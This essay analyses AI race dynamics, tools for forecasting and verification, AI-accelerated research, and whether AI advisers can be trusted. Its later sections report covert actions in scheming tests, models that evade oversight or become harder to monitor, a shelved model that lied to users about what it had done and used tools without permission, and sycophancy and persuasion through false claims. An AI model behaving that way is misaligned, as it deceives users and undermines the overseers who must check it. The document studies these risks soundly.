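Accurate information can also start a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, he made the programme a priority again, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958.

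The history of the atomic bomb shows both effects. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was clear. Soviet spies probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, but they stole technical knowledge, so their case doesn't show how much the news of an American bomb mattered by itself.

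Secrecy sometimes prevented a nuclear arms race. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and its rivals didn't know how far behind they were and didn't respond with programmes of their own. Public knowledge of a large gap could also discourage racing. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but didn't try to catch up with states that already had them.

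In these cases alarming news started or accelerated programmes, while reassuring news did little to stop those already under way. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose most of the cases to illustrate their model, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, because AI programmes are well under way, a forecast that a rival is further behind than people thought might not slow them much.

### Forecasts of danger

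A warning about the technology itself affects everyone in the race. In the earlier two-company example, once the chance of catastrophe passes 20%, it is no longer worthwhile for one company to race while the other pauses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that can slow down and speed up at any time. In its model, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of safety research.

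Suppose safety research advances half as fast as companies can develop AI. Developing at full speed adds 40 percentage points to a company's annual profit growth and takes 30 points off its rival's, and developing at half speed has half of each effect. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both slow to the pace of safety research. Slowing down together therefore lowers each company's growth by 5 points, but a company that slows down alone loses 20.

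These costs determine how the companies respond to danger. If the annual risk of disaster is below 5% once AI gets ahead of safety research, lasting restraint isn't stable. Between 5% and 20%, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Above 20%, a company gains by slowing down even if its rival races. An accurate forecast would therefore slow the race if the danger is high and speed it up if the danger is low.

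*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about high danger. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything while a catastrophe harms everyone. A company that holds back while its rival goes ahead gives up the prize and still faces the catastrophe. In this model, greater danger doesn't deter the companies and makes them deploy at an expected loss in more situations. The two models differ mainly in whether restraint by one company can bring restraint from the other.

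A warning can also reveal how powerful the technology is. A public test showing that an AI can break into banks' computer systems would frighten a cautious government, but it would also prove to a rival that someone can build such an AI.

Real people may respond to their position in the race more than to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people race in pairs. In each round a player could move 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and unsafe moves added to that player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often when they were behind and, more clearly, when their opponent had just chosen it.

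Those patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only some versions of that analysis. The risk also fell only on whoever took it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both sides. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that laggards will give up when they learn how far behind they are.

### Forecasts of whether a rival would stop

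At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to enforce such an agreement. Leaders who think this way have reason to stop or keep going depending on whether the evidence suggests that their rivals will stop.

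Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, examine how quickly such evidence has to arrive. In their model, a company that stops can't start again. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop once the danger outweighs what a company could gain on a rival that stands still. If the news is delayed, the rival keeps advancing after a company has stopped, so that company loses profits and the danger lasts longer. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race until disaster happens.

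The outcome also depends on how strongly each company suspects that the other would never stop. Both race to disaster if the suspicion is strong and almost always stop if it is weak. Between these levels, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

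Companies can also hide progress by keeping their best models for internal use. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that secretly races for six months, while safety research advances at half speed, builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay before a rival can respond is short enough. Independent evaluators inside each company would shorten that delay, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit them. Faster disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each company could still expect the other to race.

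Proof that one company has stopped also does less to slow a race than a limit on all of them. Gan finds that when one company slows to the pace it would follow under a common rule, its rivals slow too, but by less than they would under the rule. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

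The sealed inspector described in the previous section could keep forecasts of a rival's intentions separate from estimates of the gap between the companies. A company that received the answer "compliant" would learn that its rival had stopped, but not that the two were nearly tied. This protection might not last, because *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows a race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

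### The US-China gap as a political argument

The same estimate of the gap between the United States and China can support speed or restraint. If China is a few months behind, a politician could say that America shouldn't slow down, but Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that both sides most need a deal when they are nearly tied. If China is years behind, America has time to be careful, but it could also try to make its lead permanent.

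The best-known recent example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model nearly as good as the best American ones in January 2025. American leaders mostly drew the first kind of lesson from it. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Amodei judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, and argued for strict controls on chip exports to China. Both men already wanted the United States to stay ahead, so the episode shows how people used an estimate of the gap, but not that the estimate changed their minds.

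Some researchers reject the idea that a rival's progress is a reason to speed up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up because its lead is small may prompt its rival to speed up too.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to increase secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Secrecy would also make later estimates of the gap less reliable. During the missile race, it left the Air Force guessing that the Soviets had hundreds of missiles when they had only a handful.

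## Whether the tools would arrive before dangerous AI capabilities

A tool that could slow an AI race can only do so if it arrives before the race ends. Useful tools and dangerous capabilities both come from progress in the same general models, so the order in which they arrive matters more than the dates. Tools for forecasting, mediation and verification would help most if they worked well before AI could automate AI research, mount serious cyber attacks or escape human control.

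### Three possible orders

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths that AI development could take, each with different priorities.

On the first path, a silent intelligence explosion, AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. Governments then face superintelligent systems with roughly the institutions they have today. Tools that take years to spread would come too late. People who expect this path should prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps prepare a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period.

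In a turbocharged economy, AI agents speed up growth and research in many fields before the intelligence explosion begins. Some people become enormously rich and many lose their jobs. The priorities are rules for AI agents that are about as capable as people, and measures to keep any small group from gaining too much power.

If AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and cooperate before powerful independent agents exist, Forethought thinks that major unforced errors would be technically avoidable and that large-scale coordination might become feasible. People should therefore prepare ambitious coordination plans now, rely less on plans that assume today's ways of making decisions, and guard against AI assistants that mislead their users.

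Forethought considers two arguments for preparing only for the silent path. Progress may be too fast for other uses of AI to spread, and a few prepared people might have unusual influence in a crisis that nobody else expected. It replies that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that the people worried about AI often seem badly placed to help in a sudden crisis. It also thinks people can change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. The silent path looks the most dangerous, so speeding up other uses of AI might help the world avoid it.

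Events in 2026 fit parts of all three paths. AI systems already write about half of the notes that X shows its users, which fits the third path. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $33.2 billion in nine months, which fits the second path. But the company's most capable models are unreleased, so the public sees AI progress late, as on the silent path. Forethought's point about large jumps is only partly reassuring, because an intelligence explosion could come from steady acceleration.

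### What had arrived by late 2026

AI forecasting improved quickly. Telling the Future, written by a forecaster, argued in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, then reversed that view in August 2026. By then the best AI systems had probably matched the best people, though only on questions that resolve within months. AI mediation has worked mainly with volunteers. Checks on what chips are running, which could help verify a pause in AI development, have reached a pilot on one rack of chips.

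Several dangerous capabilities had arrived too. AI companies define thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and each company judges whether its own models have reached them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. In June 2026 its system card for Claude Mythos 5 stated that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the next threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

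OpenAI first treated a model as a "High" cyber risk in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level, "Critical" (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both limit access to their models' full cyber abilities. Observer reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, only to vetted organisations. Such limits give defenders some time, but only until a less careful developer catches up.

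| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as a "High" cyber risk | OpenAI's own judgement |
| July 2026 | AI forecasters probably match superforecasters on a benchmark | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI places a model at "Critical" for cyber risk | OpenAI's own judgement |
| 5 September 2026 | An AI wins a seasonal Metaculus Cup | Public contest |
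| October 2026 | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as a year earlier | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| November 2026 | Anthropic reports crossing its own threshold for faster AI research | Anthropic's own judgement |

Expert-level forecasting and critical cyber ability arrived within about two months of each other. Tools for verifying a pause are still well behind both.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

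The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this.

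CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

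80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the main dispute about the public evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one unusually large training run produced a one-off jump in the scores, and that allowing for it reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but the main reasons are in the redacted evidence. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller compared with other companies' models, so the company may partly have been catching up.

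Self-reported figures are much higher. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, though more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because people find it hard to estimate such effects. The figure of 12 deserves the same caution because it comes from informal polls and interviews.

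Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic then announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed it.

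The result surprised some specialists. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt now thinks the report makes superintelligence within one to two years considerably more likely, and Shlegeris puts the chance of it within a year at about one in three. Forecasters who have just been badly wrong may be wrong again, in either direction, but people who hope to have the tools ready in time should plan for the possibility that they have only a year or two.

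### Four ways to bring a tool forward

Forethought proposes four ways to bring a useful tool forward:

- **Data.** Builders can collect examples, such as records of bad decisions and what went wrong, and create tests of how well a tool performs. Tests speed up progress because developers can train systems to do well on them.
- **Scaffolding.** This is the software around a general model that guides it through a task, for instance by telling it when to search and when to start helper agents.
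- **Computing power.** As AI does more of the research, whoever allocates computing power will decide which tools improve fastest. Supporters can try to persuade companies and governments to spend some of it on these tools.
- **Barriers to use.** A tool may need a simpler interface, better privacy protection or a trusted brand, and the institutions that should use it may need to prepare.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, most of which are general models with scaffolding. On that estimate, the start-ups that built these systems have brought good forecasting forward by about half a year, largely through scaffolding.

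Barriers to use also affect who gets the tool first. According to a start-up founder quoted in The Straits Times, hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they see a chance of profit. Mantic has also worked for the British government, but public institutions usually adopt software slowly. Without deliberate effort, a forecasting tool could mostly help traders during the months when it would be most valuable.

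### When three months would matter

A gain of a few months puts a protective capability ahead of the danger it counters only if the two would otherwise arrive close together.

Suppose two laboratories want to agree on a pause before either has an AI that can run whole research projects alone. At the old pace of progress, that AI is 24 months away. To verify the pause, engineers need six months to design a system and ten months to install it in data centres and get both sides' approval. AI can speed up the design but not the installation or approval. Suppose also that early preparation cuts the ten months to seven. The table shows the months until the AI and the verification system are ready.

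| Pace of AI-driven work | Dangerous AI | Verification | Verification with early preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| Twice as fast | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Three times as fast | 8 | 12 | 9 |

If AI progresses at twice the old pace, getting verification three months earlier means it arrives two months before the dangerous AI instead of one month after. At the old pace, verification arrives in time even without those three months, and at three times the old pace, it arrives too late even with them.

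The time gained also depends on which step is shortened. If AI doubled the pace of design work, saving the laboratories what used to be three months of it would gain them only a month and a half. Faster AI makes the slow human steps more important, so people should start on those first.

A slowdown would help much more than early preparation. Slowing AI progress from double its old pace back to its old pace would delay dangerous AI by 12 months. But a slowdown needs wide agreement. Rivals may refuse to slow down until they can verify each other's compliance, yet they may need a slowdown to finish the verification system. Short voluntary pauses could help, but only if they lasted long enough to install the hardware.

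Nobody knows when verification or dangerous AI will arrive. If verification were equally likely to arrive anywhere from 12 months before dangerous AI to 24 months after it, speeding it up by three months would have about an 8% chance (3 months out of 36) of changing the order. That could justify a cheap project when the stakes are this high, though the chance is much smaller than the claim about reversing the order might suggest. Getting a tool earlier can also help without changing the order, because people have longer to learn how far to trust it.

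### Whether better models will make today's work obsolete

Critics can cite the six-month lead of specialised forecasting systems as an argument against the proposal. If the next general model does the same job without scaffolding, the builders' work will soon be worthless. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the precedent of deep learning making earlier automated translation tools obsolete.

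Forethought replies that a temporary lead may still be vital if it comes at a crucial time, and that early work can make later work faster. The first reply helps only if somebody can guess when the crucial time will be. Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, proposed a way to choose projects that would last. A durable project should meet two conditions:

1. It should respect the "bitter lesson", an observation from AI research that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge.
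2. It should avoid problems that industry already has strong reasons to solve.

A scaffold that forces a model to calculate a base rate before doing anything else fails the first condition, because Finnveden expects future systems to decide for themselves when a base rate helps. Software that writes thousands of forecasting questions and later checks the answers meets that condition, because it produces more training data when given more computing power. Making AI agents better at long tasks fails the second condition, since every large AI company is working on it. Experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth probably meet both conditions.

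Finnveden also wanted developers to try training models on text in date order. A copy saved partway through would have no training data about later events, so researchers could use it to test forecasting methods on past questions without the answers having leaked into training. Developers would have to choose this order before a big training run starts, which is a reason to run small trials early.

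Forecasting now meets the second condition less well than it did in 2024. Forecasting start-ups have raised millions of dollars and hedge funds pay for forecasts, so predictions of next month's oil price no longer need charitable support. Forecasts of what would happen if governments agreed to pause AI development probably still do, because few customers will pay for them and nobody can check them quickly.

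### How the bottlenecks shift

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* extends the obsolescence argument. Forethought says that two years ago the main obstacle to good tools was model quality, but now it is often that nobody has put in the effort to build them. Once AI does most research and software development, anyone with enough computing power could build a strong tool quickly. Forethought expects computing power, trust and ground truth to become the main bottlenecks.

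The companies with the most computing power are also building the most dangerous systems. Observer reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A thousandth of that, about $71 million, would exceed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Persuading one AI company to devote a tiny share of its computing power to the tools might therefore achieve more than many small grants, but it would also leave that company in control of the tools.

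People take time to trust new tools, and automation may not shorten that time much. Forethought suggests getting early versions into use even if they aren't very good, so that people become familiar with them and builders learn from the feedback. But people might come to rely on a mediocre tool and not switch when a better one appears. Forethought doubts that waiting would prevent this, because some tool will be first anyway.

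Programmers can test code by running it, which partly explains why AI became so good at programming. People can also check short-range forecasts against what happens, so automated research could improve these forecasts without much human help. But there is no reliable test of whether an explanation makes a hard question clearer or only feels satisfying. If builders train a system to please its users, it may learn to persuade them instead of informing them.

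Forethought therefore recommends work that later AI systems won't speed up much. Builders could collect examples of wise decisions, or record researchers' discussions as they happen, since nobody can recreate those afterwards. They could also look for ways to detect subtly misleading tools. Small organisations that can't afford to build the best tools could still publish independent evaluations of them.

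### Whether the tools speed up the danger

Work on the tools could speed up AI progress in general. In its 2025 appendices, Forethought argues that a negotiation tool is peripheral to AI progress and could affect its speed only by attracting investment to AI, which would speed it up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small.

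Other tools could have larger side effects, because methods that automate research in one field may help automate it in others. Forethought would then weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against the benefit of powerful AI arriving later, which would give the world more time to prepare. People disagree about how much that extra time is worth, so they can reach different conclusions about the same tool.

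Finnveden separates AI that helps people understand and predict the world from AI that helps them build new technology. People building technology usually get quick feedback and can divide a problem into specialised parts, while forecasting and policy analysis involve messier evidence and more political bias. Because of these differences, he thinks developers might be able to improve AI's understanding faster than its ability to build. He advises against working on how to train models on synthetic text, even though that could help with long-range forecasting, because it would also make AI more capable in general.

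Forecasting tools are the hardest to separate from tools that speed up AI research. Part of a researcher's skill is predicting which experiments will work, and a good general forecasting tool could do that for an AI laboratory as easily as it could predict elections for a ministry.

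## Whether a trustworthy AI adviser requires solved alignment

A tool that arrives in time must also be trustworthy. Where people can check its answers, ordinary testing can show that it is trustworthy, even though alignment is unsolved. But nobody can quickly check advice on whether to let a company build an AI that improves itself, and this kind of advice matters most for AI risk.

### The circularity objection

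Critics can argue that relying on AI advisers assumes a solution to the problem the advisers are supposed to help with:

1. Advice about AI risk is worth most when the adviser is more capable than the people it advises.
2. A very capable AI may have aims that its developers didn't intend.
3. Such an AI could give good advice until bad advice served those aims better.
4. People can't tell it from an honest adviser until researchers have solved alignment.
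5. So AI advisers can't replace alignment research.

Step 1 is only partly true, because many of the tools save labour and don't need to exceed human judgement. An adviser no wiser than a good analyst could still be very useful if it cost a few dollars and worked in ten minutes. Step 2 is only a claim about what may happen, and few supporters would deny it. The dispute is mostly about step 4. Supporters can reply that people can score an adviser's forecasts, limit it to narrow tasks, audit it, or have rival models check it.

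### Answers that people can check

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that its adviser is deceptive. It checks 100 of the adviser's answers and finds them all correct. An adviser that got 5% of answers wrong would have a perfect record less than 1% of the time, so the adviser is unlikely to be careless. But a deceptive adviser waiting for a more important question would also have answered all 100 correctly, so the record gives the ministry no reason to lower its 10% estimate.

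Random checks help if the adviser can't tell which answers people will check, because every lie then carries some risk of discovery. They work better for advice that people need often, such as monthly forecasts of food prices, than for a single very high-stakes decision, where one successful lie might be worth the risk. Forethought warns that very long-range forecasts could also mislead people without anyone noticing, because nobody will know the answers for decades.

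Narrow tools only need to be reliable in practice. A program that checks whether a photograph appears on the page a note cites can be useful even if nobody understands its inner workings, because a person can compare the two pictures. The program also can't do much harm if it can only output "same" or "different". This argument applies to much of what the tools do today.

Someone who trusts an AI tool to trace quotations may start asking it which experts to believe, but its record with quotations is little evidence that its advice on experts is reliable. Many narrow tools also run on general models, so a narrow task doesn't guarantee a simple system. An AI inspector that can only answer "compliant" or "not compliant" still has to understand unfamiliar code, and a single wrong answer could end a treaty or hide a violation.

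### What safety tests have found

AI models have behaved deceptively in tests. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) summarises tests of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, for "covert actions", which are actions a model takes and hides. After developers trained the models to consult written principles against deception before acting, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

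That is a large improvement, but rare serious failures remained. The models may also have become better at recognising tests, in which case some of the fall would reflect models behaving well only when they think they are being tested. Tests can't easily distinguish this from a real improvement, as predicted in step 4 of the objection.

Evidence from OpenAI's models in September 2026 was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised tasks. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, had become harder to monitor. According to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI also warned that Astra can at times evade human oversight. So a model can score better on alignment tests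 while it becomes harder for people to see why it behaves well.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models.

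The decision is partly reassuring, because the tests found the problem and the company acted on it. But it also shows that users can't assume a new version is as honest as the last one. Testers can catch a model lying about its actions by comparing its report with a log of what it did, but they have no such log to check if an adviser puts the risk of a catastrophe at 3% when its own best estimate is 30%.

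Auditors can test an adviser for bias even when nobody knows the right answers. They could ask it whether regulators should restrict company A, then ask again with the names swapped. If the advice changes, the adviser is favouring one of the companies. They could also check which sources it read and which it left out. Forethought wants systems open enough for outsiders to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. But these checks would miss an adviser that underestimates the danger from every company equally.

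### Rival models as a check

If three models each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. But if half of each model's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three will miss about 5% of errors, so using three models instead of one only halves the failure rate.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives reasons to expect shared mistakes. It tested groups of AI agents working together on writing code, hiring and reviewing scientific papers, and found that their behaviour converged. In the coding task, interaction hid and amplified errors the agents shared. In hiring, biased agents still influenced the group long after they were removed. Mixing different models did not reduce these risks.

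These agents were talking to each other. A ministry could instead ask several models separately and compare their answers, so that they couldn't copy one another. This would not remove mistakes caused by similar training data or commercial interests. Many AI companies would gain if their models downplayed catastrophic risks, so asking models from three companies wouldn't cancel that bias. An adviser from a university or a rival government might help more, if it were good enough.

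Using AI to judge AI also creates a regress. If one model trains or grades the next, people need a reason to think the first model's subtle errors will shrink over time rather than grow. Forethought identifies this problem but says it has no clear picture of the solution.

### Epistemic misalignment

Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth in ways they don't notice. This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming. Developers improve a system by rewarding some measure of good answers, and a powerful system may score very well on that measure without becoming more truthful. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

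Forethought's example is the moral status of digital minds. A convincing but mistaken argument might persuade people to hand the universe to AIs that feel nothing, or to mistreat AIs that do feel. Nobody could catch the error by waiting to see what happened. An AI that seeks power would make this worse, because it could mislead people where they can't check its answers.

Sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the most familiar version of the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, which the company attributed to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. Users noticed because the flattery was crude. They would find it much harder to notice if an adviser gave slightly higher risk estimates to cautious officials than to bold ones.

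Epistemic misalignment complicates the circularity objection that a trustworthy AI adviser requires solved alignment. If developers intend an adviser to give answers that experts find insightful, a perfectly aligned adviser will give those answers even when the experts are wrong. Solving alignment would remove the danger of an adviser with hidden aims, but people would still need a way to tell good philosophical or strategic advice from advice that only sounds good.

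### How persuasive a bad adviser could be

Users might be the last safeguard, if they can recognise bad advice and reject it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that come close to testing this. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader. They weren't told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The table compares their change in opinion with that of people who had chatted to an AI about a non-political topic.

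| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could study the AI that had beaten them and practise against it. After that, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

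The lead vanished when the AI had to write at human length and speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable, as their sense that it had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

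A company that trained an adviser on users' ratings could end up rewarding false claims as much as true ones. Limiting advisers to short, slow answers might give people more chance to think, but it would also make the advisers much less useful.

In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

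When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had become undetectable. This is reassuring about a single conversation with a stranger, but less so about an adviser that a minister consults every morning. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Their participants were paid volunteers, and officials with their own experts may be harder to persuade.

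### The wise advisers proposal

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber gives the most hopeful account of AI advisers, in which good ones would help people avoid a dangerous intelligence explosion. He sets three conditions: people must turn to AI systems for advice, the systems must deserve this trust by using reliable methods for finding the truth, and they must share standards that let advisers and people trust each other's reasoning. He argues that such advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it was dangerous, and that humanity could then coordinate around the warning.

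He describes two ways this might happen. In one, everyone has a trusted adviser. Each adviser explains what its user could lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and correctly infers that other people's advisers are telling them the same. The danger becomes common knowledge, and a large majority of the world demands a halt. In the other, each government may want to sabotage its rivals' AI projects before one of them gains a decisive advantage. Good advisers would help governments understand the situation and avoid a catastrophic mistake.

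Goldhaber stresses that nobody should build the advisers to favour a halt, because a fixed conclusion would destroy the trust that makes them useful. This is an important strength, because people who think the danger is exaggerated should expect the advisers to agree with them, and so could support the proposal too.

But "if and only if" is too strong. Even an ideal adviser works from incomplete evidence, so it would sometimes warn about a step that turned out to be safe. It would usually give a probability, and clients with different stakes could respond to it differently.

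Loyal advice can also lead to a race. In the earlier dilemma between two companies, racing gives a company a higher average payoff whatever its rival does, if the risk of catastrophe is below 20%. If the risk is 10%, an honest adviser would tell each company to race, and each would get an average payoff of 0.9, compared with 4 if both paused.

The advisers could add that a verified agreement would be better for both, and Goldhaber expects them to recommend hardware and institutions to verify it. The result would depend on whether verification works. Advisers that represented the public might do better, because they would count the losses that companies leave out.

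Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt. The advisers might entrench what each user already believes, companies might falsely market their systems as truthful, and wise advisers might take longer to build than merely clever ones. He assumes that advisers will produce good answers and admits that it might be too hard to confirm that they do. The proposal therefore describes what people would gain if they could answer the circularity objection, but doesn't answer it.

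### Whether advisers would share standards

In a footnote, Goldhaber considers whether good reasoning alone would lead to shared standards. He refers to the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that if two perfectly rational people start from the same probabilities, and their later estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Goldhaber doesn't assume that advisers will be perfectly rational, so he lists shared standards as a separate condition.

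The assumption about starting points is at least as demanding. Suppose one adviser starts with a 1% probability that a new training method is dangerous and another starts with 30%. Both then see a test result that is three times as likely if the method is dangerous. The first should move to about 3% and the second to about 56%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are now further apart. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment disagreed in a similar way.

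If developers built all advisers from the same model, the advisers would share the same starting points and agree, but a thousand copies of one model provide little more evidence than one copy. Agreement between advisers that rival companies or countries built separately would be much better evidence, but it is harder to get. A Chinese official may not accept an American adviser's standards, and an American official is just as likely to reject a Chinese adviser's.

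Partial agreement could be dangerous. If cautious advisers persuade some companies to slow down while the rest follow bolder advice, the cautious companies lose influence and the race continues without them. Shared standards are more realistic for limited questions, such as what counts as a treaty violation or how to score a forecast, because the parties can agree on the standards before they know which of them the answer will favour.

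### Dependence and trust lock-in

Even a reliable adviser could weaken the judgement of the people who are supposed to check it. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review by 30 researchers, identifies three main ways in which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. AI can persuade and manipulate people, people can hand over too much of their thinking to it, and feedback between people and AI systems can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. Yang and colleagues expect these effects to strengthen each other, though they also think AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, but not by default. The 30 researchers include Hackenburg and several of those behind the conspiracy-theory experiments, so the review isn't fully independent of the evidence on persuasion.

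*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI help gave up sooner and did worse when they later worked without it. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a deeper form of dependence, in which people leave it to an AI to form and maintain their beliefs. Several replies to the circularity objection rely on capable people to score, audit and overrule the advisers, but an official who has let an AI assess every risk for five years may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong.

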